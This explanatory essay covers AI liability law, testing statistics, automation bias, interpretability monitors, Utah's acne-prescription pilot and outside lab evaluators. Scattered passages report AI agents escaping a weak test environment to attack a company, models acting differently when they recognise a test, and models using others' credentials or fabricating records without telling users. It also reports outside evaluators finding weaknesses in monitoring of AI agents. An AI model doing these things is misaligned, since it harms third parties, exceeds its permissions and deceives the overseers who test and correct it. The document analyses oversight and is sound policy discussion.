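OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents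 can take dangerous actions no human directed.

Pusateri's reply could work against OpenAI, because if every major laboratory had identified the problem before July, a reasonable developer would have expected it. The reply helps OpenAI more if the laboratories recognised the problem only afterwards, or if none of them had a reliable way to prevent it.

The outcome also depends heavily on how a court describes the harm. OpenAI may well have been unable to foresee that these agents would attack this company in this way, but it is much harder to argue that nobody could have expected an agent with hacking skills to escape a weak test environment and attack someone. The state uses the broader description, which fits the usual rule that a defendant can be liable without having foreseen the details.

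The state's use of OpenAI's own warnings could lead developers to publish fewer warnings, if publishing them makes a company easier to sue. The reasonable-person standard limits this problem, because a company that avoids looking for risks can still be liable for those it should have known about.

California's suit against OpenAI may not settle how foreseeability works in negligence, because the state has not sued for negligence. According to the International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law and created a public nuisance, a danger to the community at large. It seeks court orders to change the company's practices, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

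### Which losses the law covers without fault

The EU directive does most to close the compensation gap for physical injuries. A victim can recover from a manufacturer without proving that anyone was at fault. If several companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from one of them, which can then recover a share from the others. This leaves the companies, rather than the victim, to deal with the problem of many hands. In the pushchair case, the maker of an unsafe robot would have to pay in full even if the vandals' stickers had contributed to the accident. Careful makers also have a reason to keep looking for defects, because they must pay for the harm caused by any they miss.

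The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover financial loss on its own, discrimination, or a breach of privacy. The executive who missed a meeting because of Matthias's elevator would get no compensation under it. Victims generally lose their right to compensation after ten years, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. If the liable company is bankrupt, compensation depends on whether the country has a fund for such cases.

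The farmer whom a network wrongly diagnosed with lung cancer could claim for the animals he sold and the journey he made only if these losses resulted from an injury or a recognised psychological illness. He would also have to show that the network was defective, because even liability without fault requires a defect. If its makers had measured a false-alarm rate of 3% and told the clinic, a court might well decide that the public can't expect a better test. He would then probably have to bear the losses himself.

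## What human oversight can still do

Overseers cannot inspect a learned solution before training has produced it, but they can still try to prevent harm by deciding what to ask for, which test the network has to pass, where people may use it and when to stop using it. A hospital, for example, can ask for a network that errs towards false alarms rather than missed cancers, and insist on a test with images from its own microscope. It can avoid using the network on patients unlike those in the test, and return to its old procedure if errors increase. None of these decisions requires knowing how the network recognises a cancer.

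### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act turns part of this into a legal duty. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Some safeguards the provider builds in, and others it leaves to the deployer, the business or agency that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

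- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance,
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output,
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A deployer may act on a match only after two competent people have each confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

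Article 14 requires the overseer to know what a network can do and where it fails, but not how it reaches its outputs. Someone can find out these capabilities and failures by testing, but even this standard is demanding for a large language model.

The article does not apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit checks and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Lawmakers set these later dates in a July 2026 amendment because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

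Systems already on the market on those dates fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital that bought a diagnostic network in early 2028 might therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying. It is unclear whether retraining the same architecture on the same data would count as a design change, although the new network might diagnose some patients differently.

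### What a clean test proves

An overseer's knowledge of a network's limitations comes mostly from tests. Suppose testers try a network on n cases and it fails on none of them. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure can easily stay out of a small test. If each case fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a completely clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers look for the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

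(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n independent trials produces no failures, then by the statistical rule of three, the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were higher than the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would produce no failures.

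| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a network completes 3,000 trials without a failure and people then use it a million times a day, it could still fail up to about 1,000 times a day. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but these trials cannot show that. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1,600 a day.

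The bound also applies only to one set of weights. If testers find a failure and the developers retrain the network, the result is a different learned solution, and testers must restart the count from zero.

The trials have to be independent. If the 3,000 images came from only 30 patients, 100 from each, and the network tended to be right or wrong on all of a patient's images, the test would give little more information than 30 independent trials, and the bound would be close to 10%. Testers must also be able to recognise failures. If they notice only half, the bound doubles.

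The trials also have to resemble the uses, and this condition is the easiest to break. Suppose all 3,000 test images came from one type of microscope, but 5% of the million images the network later processes each day come from another. The clean test doesn't measure how the network performs on those 50,000 images. If it fails on a fifth of them, that makes 10,000 failures a day, ten times the supposed maximum. More trials with the old microscope would tighten the bound, but it still wouldn't apply to images from the new one. The remedy is to test on those images too, but someone first has to notice that the change of microscope matters.

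OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how language models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. The company found that models which often reason about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they know someone is checking. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models but less useful for estimating how often a model would misbehave.

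OpenAI also has AI agents search for failures by changing a task, watching how the model responds and trying again. The agents have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a job, and models that made up replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can find a failure too rare to appear in 3,000 random trials. But the agents pick cases where a failure seems likely, so the results do not show how common the failure is, and an unsuccessful search gives no 3/n bound.

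### Reading a finished model's internals

Tests show what a network does on the cases someone tried. If people fully understood its internals, they could in principle also predict what it would do in other cases. Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards this for years by splitting networks into parts that people can understand and describing how the parts work together.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team turned towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers made a similar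 change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

One of the translation tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy describes a list of numbers from inside the model in words, and the second tries to reproduce the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reproduction is close to the original. A close match suggests that the description contained most of the information in the numbers.

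The researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down, so a person reading only its visible reasoning would have missed them. The researchers also tried the method on a model that developers had deliberately made misaligned. AI agents using it were better at identifying what was wrong with the model than agents using other methods, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

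Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that only trained researchers could interpret the results of earlier tools, whereas anyone can read a sentence. But training rewards accurate reproduction of the numbers and does not directly reward a true description, so a fluent sentence may contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods, which an overseer reading thousands of descriptions a day could not do.

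These tools can detect a hidden aim or suspicion while it is active, perhaps early enough to stop an agent before it acts. They provide no information about inputs the model has not yet received. Nick Cammarata's finding that most neurons have one main function has made some researchers more hopeful about fully explaining neural networks, but thezvi concludes that it does not mean they will do so soon. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

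### Whether people catch wrong advice

If neither tests nor tools can rule out mistakes, a person can check each output, but this works only if the person notices the mistakes.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

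| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misjudged more than half of the images that came with bad advice. They were in a study rather than treating patients, so they may have been less careful than usual. But they also had more reason to stay suspicious than a reviewer in a hospital, because almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, while a hospital's machine might be wrong only a few times in a hundred.

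A reviewer can also add mistakes by overruling correct advice. Suppose a network is wrong in 3% of cases and a doctor catches 45% of these errors, which lowers the error rate by 1.35 percentage points. If she also wrongly overrules the network in 2% of the cases it got right, she adds 1.94 points, and the error rate rises to 3.59%. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an analysis of 106 experiments, found a similar pattern. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Checking every output may therefore become less useful for reducing errors as networks improve.

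Governments nevertheless rely on human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require some human involvement in decisions made with AI. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but he found that the evidence suggests they can't. He also thinks the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and sellers avoid responsibility for them. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan and decide whether to approve it.

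Other evidence is more favourable to human oversight. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers who decide which reports of child abuse an American agency should investigate. A technical fault had caused their software to show some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's permission to overrule it. They did not know about the fault, but they had information of their own, such as what the caller had told them, whereas the radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly judged.

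Johann Laux takes a different approach in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions around that fact, as democracies do with officials. For instance, overseers would have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and decide in groups. His proposal is compatible with much of what Green wants, and both would stop treating a person's presence as a safeguard in itself.

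Article 14 is open to Green's criticism, although it is more specific than many older rules. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that providers must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, and that this duty is hard to enforce. A radiologist can know about the bias and still follow a wrong suggestion. Measuring what reviewers do would be a better check. A hospital could mix cases with deliberately wrong advice into its doctors' normal work and count how many they catch, or have doctors record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

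### Starting with a hundred patients

People can also start with a few low-risk cases and check less as evidence accumulates. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an app from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, the app sends prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample.

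Accounts of the later stages differ. HealthDay reports weekly reviews for the 400 patients, then a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes daily reviews, then weekly samples.

This pilot reduces risk largely by limiting how the app can be used. The app can choose from only eight creams and gels. It may treat only adults with mild to moderate acne and must turn away pregnant women and people with weakened immune systems, among others, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. It also refers patients to a doctor when it is not confident enough, but its makers cannot rely on it to flag every mistake because a network can be confident and wrong. Utah does not know how the network judges a face, but the limits mean that the worst mistake is probably a rash or a month of ineffective treatment.

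The rule of three estimates what the stages can establish. If the physicians find no harmful prescriptions among the first 100, the rate could still be as high as 3%. If they find none among the first 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. A bad reaction that affects one patient in 5,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 500. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Finding no harmful prescriptions in that many cases would give a much lower upper bound, but only for patients and photographs like those in the test.

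Reviewing a random 10% of prescriptions is a good way to find common faults. A fault that affects 30 prescriptions has about a 96% chance of appearing in the sample, but a fault that affects only one has a 10% chance, and that patient already has the medicine. Patients also check in every week, and the company has to report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, which may reveal faults the samples miss.

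Nolla must also report how often the app and the physicians agree. Agreement may not mean that the app is right, since the radiologists in the mammogram study often agreed with wrong advice. One protection against reviewers who are too comfortable with the company is that a physician chosen by Utah's medical licensing board oversees the reviews. The board had protested that nobody consulted it about an earlier pilot, in which another company's AI renewed prescriptions. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, still objects that AI should not practise medicine on its own and doubts that it can meet the standards for doctors.

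### Outside evaluators in the laboratories

Utah's officials can see prescriptions and side effects. But the makers of the largest models know much more about those models than any customer or regulator does, including what went wrong during training. Some laboratories have begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises to narrow this gap.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had only Anthropic's own report to work from when it wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it required no redactions. Under new terms that Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information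 or the models' architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction.

OpenAI followed in November by reaching an agreement with four groups. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyse models during training, METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its tests. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.

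According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

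Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, thinks this falls far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she objects that the tasks are narrow, that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Access to employees matters most for unforeseen problems, because employees can tell evaluators what to look for. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

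Outside evaluators working inside a company can find faults that it overlooked. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two outside researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of AI agents during a pilot in the summer of 2026, though they had not verified the repairs and published only a summary. Such evaluators can also reveal what a company knows but has not published. But companies still choose their evaluators, who use much the same tests and tools as the companies' own staff and so will also miss any behaviour that nobody can yet detect.

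### Deciding when to stop

Overseers need to set a rule for stopping in advance, because when the time comes they may have strong reasons to carry on. The clinic whose network reports cancer in 3% of healthy patients, for example, should expect about 30 false alarms among 1,000 healthy people, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 45. It could decide beforehand to stop using the network if it counts 46 within that group. If a new microscope raised the rate to 20%, the clinic would reach 46 after about 230 healthy patients. Some of them would already have been harmed, and the clinic would learn of the false alarms only as the results of second tests came in. Missed cancers might take years to be discovered, so a rule based on them would be much slower.

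Developers can delay training or stop it early. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Anthropic postponed training its next large model from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen its safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. That competition is also a reason to doubt that companies will always stop when they should.

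Amodei has proposed a law that would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model whose risks they consider unacceptable. Before release, they could examine test results, internal monitoring and evaluators' reports, but before training they would have only the specification, forecasts from earlier models and the company's plans for stopping.
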